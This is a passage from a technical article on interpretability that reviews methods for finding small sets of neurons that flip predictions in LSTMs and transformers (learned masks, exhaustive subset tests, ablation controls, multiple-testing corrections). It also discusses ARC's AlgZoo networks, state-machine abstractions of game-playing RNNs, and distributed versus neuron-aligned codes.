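Training adjusts γ_j, which makes a non-zero mask more or less likely, while τ controls how sharply the values cluster near the ends. The second line stretches s to the range from l to r and cuts off whatever lies outside 0 to 1. Take l = −0.1 and r = 1 as an example. Every s below about 0.09 then gives a mask of exactly 0, so the neuron stays completely untouched. The chance that a mask is not zero is

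```
P(m_j ≠ 0) = σ( γ_j − τ × log(−l / r) )
```

This is a smooth function of γ_j, so gradient descent can lower its sum over all neurons, which is the expected count. A second limit keeps the masks from settling between 0 and 1. After training, the method sets each mask to 1 if its expected value is above 0.5, and to 0 otherwise.

The last part of the loss penalises disturbing other predictions. At every position in the sentence, it compares the network's probabilities for all words before and after the change, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. It then averages the divergence over all positions, including the verb, where the prediction is meant to change.

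### What the search found

De Cao and colleagues trained on 11,000 of Lakretz and colleagues' template sentences and tested on another 1,000. They overwrote neurons either at the subject alone or at every word before the verb. Their 2021 results for number agreement are averages over three runs.

| Words at which neurons change | Penalty for disturbance | Neurons changed | Decisions flipped | KL divergence |
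|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject only | No | 5.0 | 88.0% | 0.034 |
| Subject only | Yes | 5.0 | 88.8% | 0.032 |
| Every word | No | 3.3 | 99.8% | 0.208 |
| Every word | Yes | 3.3 | 99.3% | 0.075 |

Changing five neurons at a single word flipped almost nine in ten decisions. The result held for five other networks trained from different starting points, where changing an average of 4.7 neurons flipped 88.7 percent of decisions.

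The penalty barely changed the number of neurons or the share of flipped decisions. De Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that specialised neurons handle number agreement and have no other discernible role. But when they overwrote neurons at every word, the penalty cut the disturbance by almost two thirds, so the choice of neurons and values did matter for other predictions. The sentences also came from templates with a few dozen nouns and verbs, so a neuron could have another role that never shows up in them.

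Six neurons appeared in the searches that overwrote every word. The table gives their learned values and the share of 25 runs that selected each one.

| Neuron | Value for singular sentences | Value for plural sentences | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | −0.05 | 0.53 | 100% |
| 498 | 0.53 | −0.32 | 100% |
| 776 | −1.00 | 0.52 | 100% |
| 630 | 0.43 | −0.36 | 56% |
| 988 | 0.19 | −1.00 | 44% |
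| 224 | −0.67 | 0.48 | 32% |

The columns seem to refer to the original sentence, before the intervention switches its verb between singular and plural. Neuron 776 is negative when it stores a plural, so a value of −1.00 should turn a singular verb into a plural one. By the same reasoning, −1.00 in neuron 988 should turn a plural verb into a singular one.

The search found the two number neurons and four others that had been missed when neurons were removed one at a time. But only three of the six appeared in every run. The shares of runs in which each neuron appeared add up to 4.3 neurons per run, more than the 3.3 in the summary of three runs. Because the runs ended with different sets, none can be assumed to be the smallest.

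When De Cao and colleagues overwrote neurons only at the subject, the search selected neither 776 nor 988. It selected 79, 93, 498 and 630 in every run, and two others in some runs. They suspect that these neurons start the memory, while others store it. This fits the method, which overwrites hidden values but not cell states. If neuron 776 has already stored the subject's number in its cell, changing its hidden value for one word won't erase that number.

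The published version of the paper, from 2022, has different figures. Overwriting neurons 79 and 776 at every word flipped 95.8 percent of decisions, and the search selected this pair, without neuron 988, in all ten runs. To flip decisions, De Cao and colleagues set 776 to −0.99 for singular sentences and to 0.99 for plural ones. Neuron 776 normally signals a plural with a negative value, but a large positive value apparently signals the singular, which makes 988 unnecessary. The search therefore shows which neurons can flip the decision when their values can be set freely, but the network may use its neurons differently on ordinary sentences.

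The 2022 version also compares methods for changes made only at the subject. It lists the REINFORCE and integrated-gradients searches with different limits on the number of neurons.

| Method | Neurons changed | Decisions flipped | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 5.7 | 91.5% | 0.5 hours |
| REINFORCE, tight limit | 6 | 87.6% | 3.6 hours |
| REINFORCE, loose limit | 20 | 100% | 5.2 hours |
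| Top 7 by integrated gradients, set to zero | 7 | 22.5% | – |
| Top 26 by integrated gradients, set to zero | 26 | 31.5% | – |

The comparison with REINFORCE is fairly direct, but the one with integrated gradients is not, because the mask's replacement values were learned while the top-ranked neurons were set to zero. Using learned values for those 26 neurons too would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of neurons.

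### A procedure for 1,300 neurons

These methods have different weaknesses, so the procedure below combines them to search for a small set of neurons that flips number agreement in the Gulordava network. It needs 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "the boy near the car" and "the boys near the car". Half of the pairs are for the search and half are for a final check.

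The procedure patches a neuron by replacing its hidden value and cell state right after the subject with those from the other sentence of the pair. Patching all 1,300 neurons at that point reproduces the other sentence's margin exactly, so some set of neurons always flips the decision, which zeroing does not guarantee. The thresholds are reasonable choices but not established standards.

1. Run both sentences of every pair and store the state of each neuron after the subject. Drop the pairs for which the network prefers the same verb form in both sentences. This takes 2,000 runs.
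2. Rank the neurons by integrated gradients, moving from one sentence's state to the other's in 50 steps. For 500 pairs, this takes 25,000 forward and 25,000 backward runs.
3. Patch the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, until at least 90 percent of decisions flip. This takes at most 12 sizes, or 6,000 runs.
4. Restore the neurons in that set one at a time, lowest-ranked first. Leave a neuron restored if at least 90 percent of decisions stay flipped, and repeat until a full pass restores none. For a set of 32, each pass takes at most 16,000 runs.
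5. Run a greedy search among the top 100 neurons, adding whichever one lowers the average margin most. Finding five neurons takes 245,000 runs. Keep this set if it reaches 90 percent with fewer neurons than the set from step 4.
6. If the set is still too large to study, learn a mask and replacement values from ten random starts, and record how often each neuron appears. At the speed that De Cao and colleagues report, this takes about five hours.
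7. Test the final set on the 500 pairs held back for the check. This takes 500 runs.

The procedure is complete when restoring any one neuron would bring the share of flipped decisions below 90 percent, and when the share on the held-back pairs is within two points of the share in the search. If the second condition fails, the set fits the search sentences too closely, and the search needs more sentences. Without step 6, the procedure takes roughly 340,000 runs, or about six minutes at a thousand runs per second.

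## How can one tell whether the small set is special?

Suppose a search finds five neurons that flip 90 percent of verbs, even on sentence pairs held back for a final check. These five are enough to change the verb, but another five might do it equally well, or two of the five might produce the whole effect. The five might even affect the verb without carrying any information about the subject.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested these possibilities in small transformer language models. Yavuz selected groups of 12 neurons, which are small enough to measure the effect of all 4,096 subsets. The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model in its main experiment, and its percentages may not hold for LSTMs, but the same tests work on any network.

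### Eighteen Lion King neurons

The study responds to a demonstration by the AI company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay Goodfire published in 2026, Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are legible building blocks that researchers can study directly. Yavuz recounts one of the essay's examples, in which the transformer Qwen3-32B correctly answered a riddle about the film *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. After Goodfire removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When Goodfire instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was still 0.91.

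The random neurons show that the model doesn't fail after losing just any 18 neurons in those layers. They don't show whether four of Goodfire's 18 would have been enough, or whether a different group could have had the same effect. According to Yavuz, the public write-up doesn't report how Goodfire chose the size of the group, how it removed the neurons, or what smaller subsets do. Testing every subset would take 262,144 runs for this one riddle. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's neurons, so the results below neither confirm nor refute the original example.

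### A group that passed almost every check

In Yavuz's first task, the transformer Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz selected 12 neurons from two layers. Six had the largest effects when removed one at a time, and the other six were the next highest by value times gradient.

Zeroing all 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers left it unchanged. Zeroing them also lowered the margin by 24 percent on ten questions that Yavuz had not used to select the group. When Yavuz rephrased the original questions, the same subsets had the largest effects. The effect of almost any subset was the sum of its neurons' separate effects.

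Yavuz then replaced the 12 values with those from other capital questions instead of zeros. The margin hardly changed, even when the other question had the opposite answer letter, because the neurons had nearly the same values on every question. A typical value had a magnitude of 2.53 and differed by only 0.12 from the neuron's average on the other questions. The model needed this nearly constant signal to answer well, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal was related to Paris.

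The same mistake is possible with an LSTM. Suppose a neuron has a hidden value of −0.6 on every sentence, and its output weights turn this into a constant bias towards plural verbs. Zeroing it would reduce accuracy on plural subjects but not on singular ones, which is also what happens when neuron 776 is removed from the Gulordava network. So the drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that neuron 776 stores the subject's number. Better evidence is that Lakretz and colleagues could read the number from this neuron alone at every word up to the verb.

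Resampling would test this directly. The experimenter would replace the value of neuron 776 in "the boys near the car" with its value from another plural sentence, such as "the farmers near the car", and then with its value from a singular one. If the neuron stores grammatical number, the first replacement should barely change the margin and the second should lower it. If its value is constant, neither replacement should affect the margin.

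Random neurons are a weaker control because most neurons in a large network have little effect on any one decision, so a group chosen for its large effects will nearly always have a larger effect than a random group. A stricter control uses neurons that are as active as the selected ones, since zeroing a value of 2.5 is a bigger change than zeroing one of 0.1. Yavuz's first task included such a control, using highly active neurons with low estimated effects.

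### From Scar to Simba

The second task used questions that require two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to identify the main character, Simba, and then his father's killer, Scar. Yavuz calls the intermediate answer, Simba, the "bridge". The margin was the score of the correct answer's first token (a word or part of a word) minus the score of the bridge's first token.

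Yavuz wrote 20 of these two-step chains and tested three transformers on the ones they could answer. For each chain, Yavuz set the 12 selected neurons to the values they take on a simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
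| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the smallest flipping subset | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Median size | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Flipped chains with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

No chain needed all 12 neurons to flip the answer. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that flipped it had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. The margin fell gradually as Yavuz patched more neurons, so no complete mechanism seemed to switch on at a single point.

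The random neurons never flipped an answer, but Yavuz drew only one random group per chain. With no flips in 32 draws, the true flip rate could be as high as about 9 percent. Lakretz and colleagues used a better control for the ten short-range neurons in the Gulordava network, comparing them with 1,000 random sets of ten.

Which neurons mattered did depend on the question. When Yavuz applied a group to a different chain, using values from that chain's own simpler question, the margin typically fell by 9 to 18 percent. It fell by 152 to 189 percent on the chain for which Yavuz had selected the group. A drop of more than 100 percent is a flip. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had studied a similar task with cities, states and capitals in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. According to Yavuz, they found that small sets of neurons encoded the intermediate steps, and that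 changing these neurons could change the answer.

But only part of the patching effect came from putting "Simba" into the network. When Yavuz instead patched in values from the full two-step question of an unrelated chain, the margin still fell by 85 to 92 percent in the typical case. Much of the effect therefore came from losing the right values, whatever replaced them, though the matching values added enough to make the bridge win.

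Number agreement needs the same control. Disturbing an LSTM's memory of the subject could reduce a margin of 2.0 to 0.1 without giving the network any information favoring the other grammatical number. A flip in the margin's sign is therefore stronger evidence than a large drop, and a margin that matches the other sentence's original margin is stronger still.

### Different neurons with the same effect

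Two subsets are disjoint if they have no neuron in common. When two disjoint subsets each flip the same answer, no single neuron is needed to flip it, and a search that stops at the first subset will misrepresent the mechanism.

Whether such alternatives can exist depends partly on the margin. If the effects of neurons add up, removing either of two disjoint subsets can flip the decision only if the two together contribute more than twice the margin. In the ten-neuron example from the first section, the margin is 2.0, so two such subsets would have to contribute more than 4.0. The eight supporters contribute only 3.3, so no two such subsets exist.

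This probably explains part of a pattern Yavuz found across the three models. Among chains with an original margin below 4, 13 of 15 had disjoint flipping subsets, compared with 4 of 13 chains with larger margins. Neurons that look replaceable on an easy-to-flip question can look indispensable on a harder one. Yavuz calls the result exploratory because the cut-off of 4 came from looking at the data.

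The margin can't explain all the alternatives, though. In the Llama model, the median effect of the whole group was 1.89 times the margin, so at most five of the 11 chains can have exceeded twice the margin. Yet seven had disjoint flipping subsets, so some neurons in at least two chains must have had overlapping effects. This fits another of Yavuz's measurements, in which the combined effect of groups of neurons was only about 80 percent of the sum of their separate effects.

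Overlapping neurons can have different roles. If one neuron writes the subject's number into memory and another stores it, as may happen with neurons 498 and 776 in the Gulordava network, changing either can flip the verb. Two disjoint sets that each flip the verb could therefore be two stages of one mechanism. To test this, an experimenter can change the first set and check whether the values in the second change at the following words. If they do, the first set acts at least partly through the second.

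Yavuz could find alternatives only among the 12 selected neurons, so the rest of the network may contain more. That seems likely for factual questions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that language models recall facts through several paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Yavuz notes that Méloux and colleagues had already shown that several circuits can produce the same behaviour in small networks trained on toy tasks.

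Excluding the first set of neurons and searching again is a better way to look for disjoint alternatives than repeating the search from new random starts. With random restarts, the optimiser can return to the same neurons, and De Cao and colleagues' runs all had three in common. If the search without the first set finds another five neurons that flip just as many verbs, the first five are not unique. If it needs 50, the first five are unusually powerful, even though other neurons can also flip the verbs.

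### New sentences and new networks

A set of neurons nearly always performs better on the sentences used to choose it than on others. Even if neurons differed only by noise, the five with the largest measured effects would beat five random ones on those sentences. Testing on held-out sentences reveals this error, provided they differ enough from the sentences used to choose the set. In a collection built from a few dozen nouns and verbs, the held-out sentences will reuse the same words.

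Rephrasing the input reveals neurons that depend on the wording instead of the decision. In Yavuz's second task, the subsets' effects on the original question and on its rephrasings had a rank correlation of 0.97 or 0.98 for all three models. For number agreement, one could replace "near" with "behind", add an adverb or use a relative clause. Intervening on the small set should still flip the verb's number, unless the claim is only about one type of sentence.

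More transfer isn't always better, so the experimenter needs to decide before the test which inputs the set should affect. The neurons in Yavuz's first task worked on every capital question because they carried nothing specific to any of them. A set that supposedly stores "Simba" should work on other questions about Simba but not on questions about Madrid. A number neuron should work for boys, farmers and cars, but should have little effect on a choice between "he" and "she" when both possible subjects are singular.

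None of these checks shows whether the set is an accident of one trained network. To test that, researchers have to train the same design again with different random "seeds", which determine the starting weights. They can then check whether a neuron with the same behaviour, or a set of about the same size, appears again. They can't look for neuron 776 by number, because the numbering is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons together with all their weights changes their numbers but not the network's output.

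*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explanation may be stable at one level and not at another. It cites studies of transformers in which the overall algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. Number agreement in LSTMs looks similar. Nearly all the Italian networks developed number neurons, though not always one for singular and one for plural, and De Cao and colleagues found small sets of neurons that could flip the decision in five more English networks. These replications support the claim that LSTMs of this kind tend to rely on a few neurons, but not that they all use the same circuit.

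### States that the network never visits

An intervention can also do damage when the replacement value gives the rest of the network misleading information, which Li and Janson call "spoofing". Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama compared several replacement values in transformers in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024). They propose that each neuron has a default value, usually near zero, and that moving it further from this default adds more noise to the rest of the network.

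The table gives the percentage of next tokens that the language model Mistral 7B predicted correctly after the values of a random half of its attention neurons were replaced.

| Replacement value | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60.1 |
| The neuron's most common value | 51.3 |
| Its average | 49.7 |
| Zero | 48.0 |
| Its value on random or generated text | 17.9 to 27.0 |

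All of these replacements delete the same information about the current text. Using the most common value lost only 8.8 points, so at least 24 of the points lost with values from random or generated text must be due to the inserted values themselves. No replacement was best everywhere. In a vision transformer, for example, the first three did about equally well.

Resampling was the harshest replacement here, but it had no effect in Yavuz's first task, probably because the values came from different sources. Yavuz took them from other capital questions in the same format, while Pochinkov and colleagues took them from random characters, random tokens or text written by another model. Resampling therefore doesn't guarantee a natural state.

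A state can also be unnatural even when each value in it is ordinary. Neurons 776 and 988 in the Gulordava network suppress each other, so they are rarely active together. Suppose 776 is at −0.9 and 988 is near zero after "the boys". Patching only 988 from "the boy" puts both at −0.9, a combination that may never have occurred in training. Patching both avoids this conflict, though their values may still be an unusual combination with those in the rest of the network.

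One safeguard is to record the values that the neurons in the set take together on a few thousand ordinary sentences, and check whether the altered values fall among them. Another is to measure the effect on predictions that should not change, as De Cao and colleagues did with their penalty for disturbance. If overwriting two neurons flips the verb but also ruins the prediction of the next article, the flip is weaker evidence about grammatical number.

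### When the rest of the network compensates

A removal can also do too little damage to show how important the removed part was, because other parts of the network change in response. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed attention heads from a transformer and later components partly compensated, by an amount that varied from input to input. This differs from ordinary redundancy, in which other neurons were already doing the same job before the removal.

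Experiments on mice show why it helps to remove parts both individually and together. When researchers silenced one hemisphere of a motor region while mice were preparing a movement, the activity soon recovered, but after they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Hu and colleagues interpret the two hemispheres as partly redundant modules that can restore each other. Silencing only one at a time would have made each look unimportant.

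An LSTM can compensate for a change to a neuron as it processes the words between the change and the verb. If an experimenter overwrites only the neuron's hidden value, its cell state can restore the grammatical number at the next word, and other neurons can respond to the altered hidden state.

For a neuron in the second layer, the output layer's arithmetic makes it possible to measure this response. Let d_j be the neuron's direct contribution in the original run. If the experimenter zeroes the neuron at every word, then

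```
compensation = d_j − (original margin − margin after removal)
```

Suppose a neuron contributes 1.2 to the margin, but removing it lowers the margin by only 0.7, from 2.0 to 1.3. The compensation is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, the total rise in the other neurons' direct contributions. Negative compensation means that those contributions fell, for example because the removed neuron had been keeping the other neurons' gates open.

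For the first layer there is no such shortcut, so the experimenter has to record how the second layer's values change.

### Chance findings among 1,300 neurons

Testing every neuron in a network makes it easy to find a few that stand out. Suppose removing a neuron changes accuracy by an amount that follows a bell curve across the network, and a researcher calls a neuron special if its effect is more than three standard deviations below the average. The chance of falling below this cut-off is 0.00135, so the expected number among the Gulordava network's neurons is

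```
1,300 × 0.00135 ≈ 1.8
```

If the neurons vary independently, the chance that at least two pass the cut-off is about 52 percent, and the most extreme neuron would typically be about 3.3 standard deviations below average. Finding "two special neurons" this way is therefore roughly what one should expect from a network that has none. Across 12 types of sentence, neurons would pass the cut-off about 21 times. Real effects are unlikely to follow a bell curve exactly, and a distribution with more extreme values could put more neurons past the cut-off.

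A stricter cut-off of about 3.95 standard deviations keeps the chance of any false alarm among 1,300 neurons below 5 percent. It comes from the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests.

The size of an effect is usually more informative than its rank. Removing neuron 776 lowered accuracy on 600 sentences like "the boys near the car" from 92.0 to 48.0 percent. If the sentences were independent, the standard error would be about 2.3 points, and the 44-point drop is 19 times that. The sentences aren't independent because they share words, but even if they gave only as much information as 60 independent ones, the drop would be six standard errors. By the same reasoning, finding one to five gender neurons in each French network would mean little if removing them hadn't caused large drops in accuracy.

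The other safeguard is to repeat the test on a second, independent set of sentences. If only noise pushes neurons past the three-standard-deviation cut-off, the expected number that pass both times is 1,300 × 0.00135², or about 0.002, so finding the same neuron twice would be strong evidence against chance. But a neuron can also be at the end of a bell curve because its effect really is somewhat larger than the others'. It would pass every time without being different in kind, which is another reason to look at how far it stands apart.

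Neurons 776 and 988 do well by these standards. Removing either one lowers accuracy by more than 30 points on some sentences, and three different search methods found both. However, the searches used the same network and many of the same sentences, so they are stronger evidence that this pair matters in one network than that the mechanism is general.

### Testing every subset in an LSTM

An exhaustive test is practical for an LSTM once a search has narrowed the candidates to about a dozen. For the Gulordava network, 12 candidates could be the six neurons that De Cao and colleagues found by overwriting every word, neuron 93, which they found by searching at the subject, and five of the short-range neurons not already on the list. The experimenter would patch the hidden values and cell states of each subset of these neurons right after the subject, using pairs such as "the boy near the car"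 and "the boys near the car".

Patching all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons in one direction across 500 pairs takes about two million runs, or 34 minutes at a thousand runs per second. Testing every subset of 20 neurons would take six days, and testing every subset of all 1,300 would be impossible. Exhaustive testing is unnecessary at the last step before the verb, because the direct contributions of 12 second-layer neurons determine the result for all 4,096 subsets.

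The table of results would give the smallest flipping subset for every sentence, the neurons that appear in all flipping subsets, and any disjoint alternatives. It would also show whether a set is minimal. Yavuz at first checked only whether any one neuron could be dropped, then corrected the definition to require that no smaller subset work. The two tests can give different results when adding a neuron sometimes weakens the effect.

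If an LSTM does track number agreement with two long-range neurons and many short-range ones, the short-range neurons should appear in minimal flipping subsets for "the boys", where the verb comes next. They should mostly be absent for "the boys near the car", because the second noun overwrites the number they stored.

None of the groups that found small sets in the Gulordava network reports such a test. The closest result comes from Lakretz and colleagues, who removed up to ten neurons cumulatively from each of the Italian networks. This covers only ten of the 1,023 non-empty subsets of those neurons in each network. It shows how quickly agreement fails when neurons are removed in that order, but not whether removing the third and fourth without the first two could have done the same damage.

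## How much of the network can a person understand from a few neurons?

These tests identify the neurons that matter, but they don't show how the weights turn a sentence into a verb. To see how much a person can understand from the weights, we can start with networks small enough that we don't need to search for the important neurons.

### Sixteen neurons and 432 weights

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The task ARC has studied longest is finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For 3, 1, 5, the answer is the first position.

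The network for this task is a plain recurrent network, without gates or a separate cell state. It reads one number x_t at a time and updates all its neurons together:

```
h_(t+1) = ReLU(W_hh h_t + W_hi x_t)       starting from h_0 = 0
scores  = W_oh h_n                        one score for each position
```

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. W_hh contains the weights between neurons, W_hi the weights from the input and W_oh the weights to the output. The network's answer is the position with the highest score. ARC describes its attempts on three networks of this kind.

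| Neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

A person can check the smallest network with pencil and paper. ARC built a perfect version by hand in which every weight is 1 or −1. After the network processes both numbers, its first neuron equals max(0, x_1 − x_0) and its second equals max(0, x_0 − x_1). The first position's score is the first neuron minus the second, and the second position's score is the reverse. For 3 and 5, the neurons equal 2 and 0 and the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position, which holds the smaller number. The trained network's weights have the same signs but balance only to within about one part in 2,000, so it makes mistakes when the two numbers are almost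 equal.

Under ARC's strict definition, an explanation must yield an estimate of the network's accuracy by deduction from the weights, without running the network on examples. One test is whether this estimate is as close as one made by running the network on random examples with the same amount of computation. A harder test adds up, in bits, the "surprise" of every check in the explanation that could have come out differently, plus any surprise that remains afterwards. The explanation is complete if the total is no more than the bits of optimisation used to select the network. For the ten-parameter network, the total is about 40 bits, 22 of them for two near-equalities between coefficients, and ARC considers this a plausible match for the amount of optimisation.

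For that network, ARC checked every case. The number of cases grows exponentially with sequence length, so for the 32-parameter network ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the work. For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable role and found five.

The values of neurons 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 is set to the sum of the two old values, and neuron 4 to the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or 0 if it doesn't. For the inputs 3, 1, 5, neuron 2 takes the values 0, 3, 3 and neuron 4 takes 3, 0, 2, so their sum is 3, 3, 5. Neuron 7 measures how far the newest number falls short of the largest. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same, but each leaves out one recent number.

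Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99 percent accurate. But most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in the hand-built one. Most of the 11 neurons that ARC did not explain are more densely connected than the five it explained, and the approximation errors grow as the neurons become more complex.

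In the discussion under *AlgZoo*, one reader found a formula for neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. It approximates what each of them receives from the layer's previous state:

```
recurrent input to neuron n ≈ a_n(δ) × M + b_n(δ) × max(S, 0)
```

M is the largest number so far, S is the second largest, and δ is the number of steps since M appeared. The formula accounts for 99.2 percent of the variation (R² = 0.992), though nearer 95 percent for some subsets. The reader called this far from a complete explanation, since it didn't fully account for how the weights produce the pattern or how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number. With ARC's five, this makes six neurons with a description, and the reader had not examined the other ten.

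Another reader removed neurons and found that almost every removal lowered accuracy dramatically, so this network doesn't depend on only a small set of them. Setting all inputs except the two largest to zero raised accuracy to 100 percent. This reader sorted the neurons into "comparators", "wave neurons", "bridge neurons" and three special cases. According to a later comment, the state of the whole layer follows a spiral over time, and the output weights convert the angle on the spiral into a position. A correction about a quarter as large separates sequences in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second largest does. A reply pointed out that estimating accuracy would require deducing such correlations from the weights, not just observing them.

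Having only a few neurons to study therefore doesn't guarantee an explanation. A single neuron in the Gulordava network has 5,204 parameters, 12 times as many as this entire network. Lakretz and colleagues could describe what the gates of neuron 988 do at each word, but no one can use their account to calculate from the weights that the network will be right on 87.2 percent of sentences like "the boy near the cars".

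ARC's standard may be stricter than most purposes require. The account of number agreement based on two kinds of neuron correctly predicted which verb a network trained on Italian would get wrong in nested sentences, and that is useful even without an estimate of accuracy. ARC argues for the strict standard on the grounds that large language models can easily perform the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand those models fully should first be able to understand the AlgZoo networks. This argument counts against claims of full understanding, but it doesn't rule out partial accounts that make correct predictions.

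### Game players as state machines

Some recurrent networks can be described completely. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) converted small trained networks into finite state machines and then into Python code. A finite state machine has a limited list of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The method solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. It relies on the network's memory taking a limited number of distinct values. The running maximum in the AlgZoo network can take any value, so a short list of states couldn't replace it.

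But a short list of states can mislead. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) studied recurrent networks that play seven Atari games and perform three control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress a vector and reconstruct it, to turn each memory vector and each observation into a short code of −1, 0 and 1. Running the network with these codes gives a state machine, in which each state has an action and the next observation determines the next state.

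An earlier method shrank such machines to the smallest equivalent one, which for Pong reduced 384 states to four. Danesh and colleagues found the small machines harder to understand, because they merge states that a person would see as unrelated. For example, the frames that lead into one state of the small Pong machine show quite different situations.

They therefore kept the large machine and simplified only how it was drawn, for example by showing a fixed sequence of moves as a single arrow. This left the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. Pong had one decision point, which the network reached once per round before entering one of three loops. Integrated gradients showed that the choice of loop depended mostly on the area around the ball and the tips of the paddles. A person would naturally conclude that the network chooses its shot based on the ball.

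The network chose its loop based on a very slight difference in where the ball starts in even and odd rounds, but it didn't need both loops to win. When Danesh and colleagues forced it to take the same loop every time, it still won with the maximum score of 21. They compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is an even or odd number.

They tested every decision point in this way, removing branches as long as performance stayed within a tolerance. The table gives results for five of the ten tasks, at the larger of the two code sizes they tried.

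| Task | States | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | 8 | 7 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 204.9 | 197.3 |

No decision points were left in any of the seven Atari games. These games were deterministic (the same moves always had the same results), so the networks could have played equally well from a fixed list of moves, without seeing the screen. In CartPole, which starts from random positions, two decision points remained, and they made sense. The network pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right. The Lunar Lander machine still had so many decision points that Danesh and colleagues could not describe it concisely.

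The ball's position influenced the choice of loop in Pong, but it would be a mistake to infer that the choice helped the network win. Similarly, a neuron might determine which of two equally good words a language model writes. Changing this neuron could reliably flip the choice, and the flip would look important on a plot of margins, but it would not affect the quality of the text. Number agreement is a safer test because only one of the two verb forms is correct.

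Danesh and colleagues' approach is also limited to machines of a manageable size. In Atari games with added randomness, different runs of the same network mostly passed through different states, and the resulting machines were too large to analyse easily.

### Many neurons, one direction

The reader who described the AlgZoo network as a spiral had stopped counting neurons. There is a good mathematical reason to consider this. Suppose a signal z spreads equally over n neurons, so that each has the value z/√n. Now define a direction u, a list of n weights that are all 1/√n. The weighted sum of the neurons' values is

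```
u · h = n × (1/√n) × (z/√n) = z
```

If we measure the layer along u and along n − 1 other directions perpendicular to it, the first measurement contains the whole signal and the others are all zero. With four neurons and z = 1, the values are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in the original coordinates and (1, 0, 0, 0) in the new ones. The effective number of contributors falls from four to one, although the network hasn't changed. Whether a code counts as distributed therefore depends on the coordinates we use to describe it.

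When n neurons contribute equally to the signal along a direction u, setting one of them to zero removes only 1/n of that signal, while erasing u removes all of it.

At the last step before the verb, the margin is a weighted sum of the hidden values plus a constant, so it always depends on a single direction, which is given by the weight differences. In the ten-neuron example from the first section, erasing this direction brings the margin from 2.0 to exactly 0. A single direction would also determine the margin in a network with ten thousand neurons, so some claims about directions are less impressive than they sound. A direction becomes informative when it also explains how the network builds up the signal or keeps it from word to word.

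A search over directions also has far more candidates than a search over neurons, since the Gulordava network has 1,300 neurons but infinitely many directions. If a researcher records the network's 1,300 hidden values on 1,000 sentences and labels the sentences at random, some direction will almost always separate the two labels perfectly, because there are more weights to adjust than sentences. Testing on new sentences is therefore even more important for a direction than for a single neuron.

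An LSTM's gates, however, do give individual neurons a special status. If a layer only added up its inputs, one could rotate its coordinates and adjust the weights to match, and nothing in the network's behaviour would reveal which coordinates were the original ones. But each forget gate multiplies the memory of one neuron. Suppose the signal z is spread equally over the cell states of n neurons, with forget gates f_1 to f_n. After one step without new input,

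```
signal left along u          = z × average of the f_j
signal turned away from u    = z × standard deviation of the f_j
```

If half the gates are at 1 and half are at 0.5, the part of the signal along u keeps 75 percent of the original length, and a part with 25 percent of that length goes into a pattern that u doesn't capture. The signal keeps its direction only if all the gates have the same value. A signal in one neuron stays in that neuron during this step, whatever the values of the other gates, because the equation for its cell state doesn't include any other neuron's cell state.

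Arora and colleagues call coordinates with this status a "privileged basis", in which the architecture makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons. But training can still spread information over many neurons, for the reasons given earlier, and an LSTM can preserve a signal in many neurons by keeping their forget gates open together.

### The line in the sentiment networks

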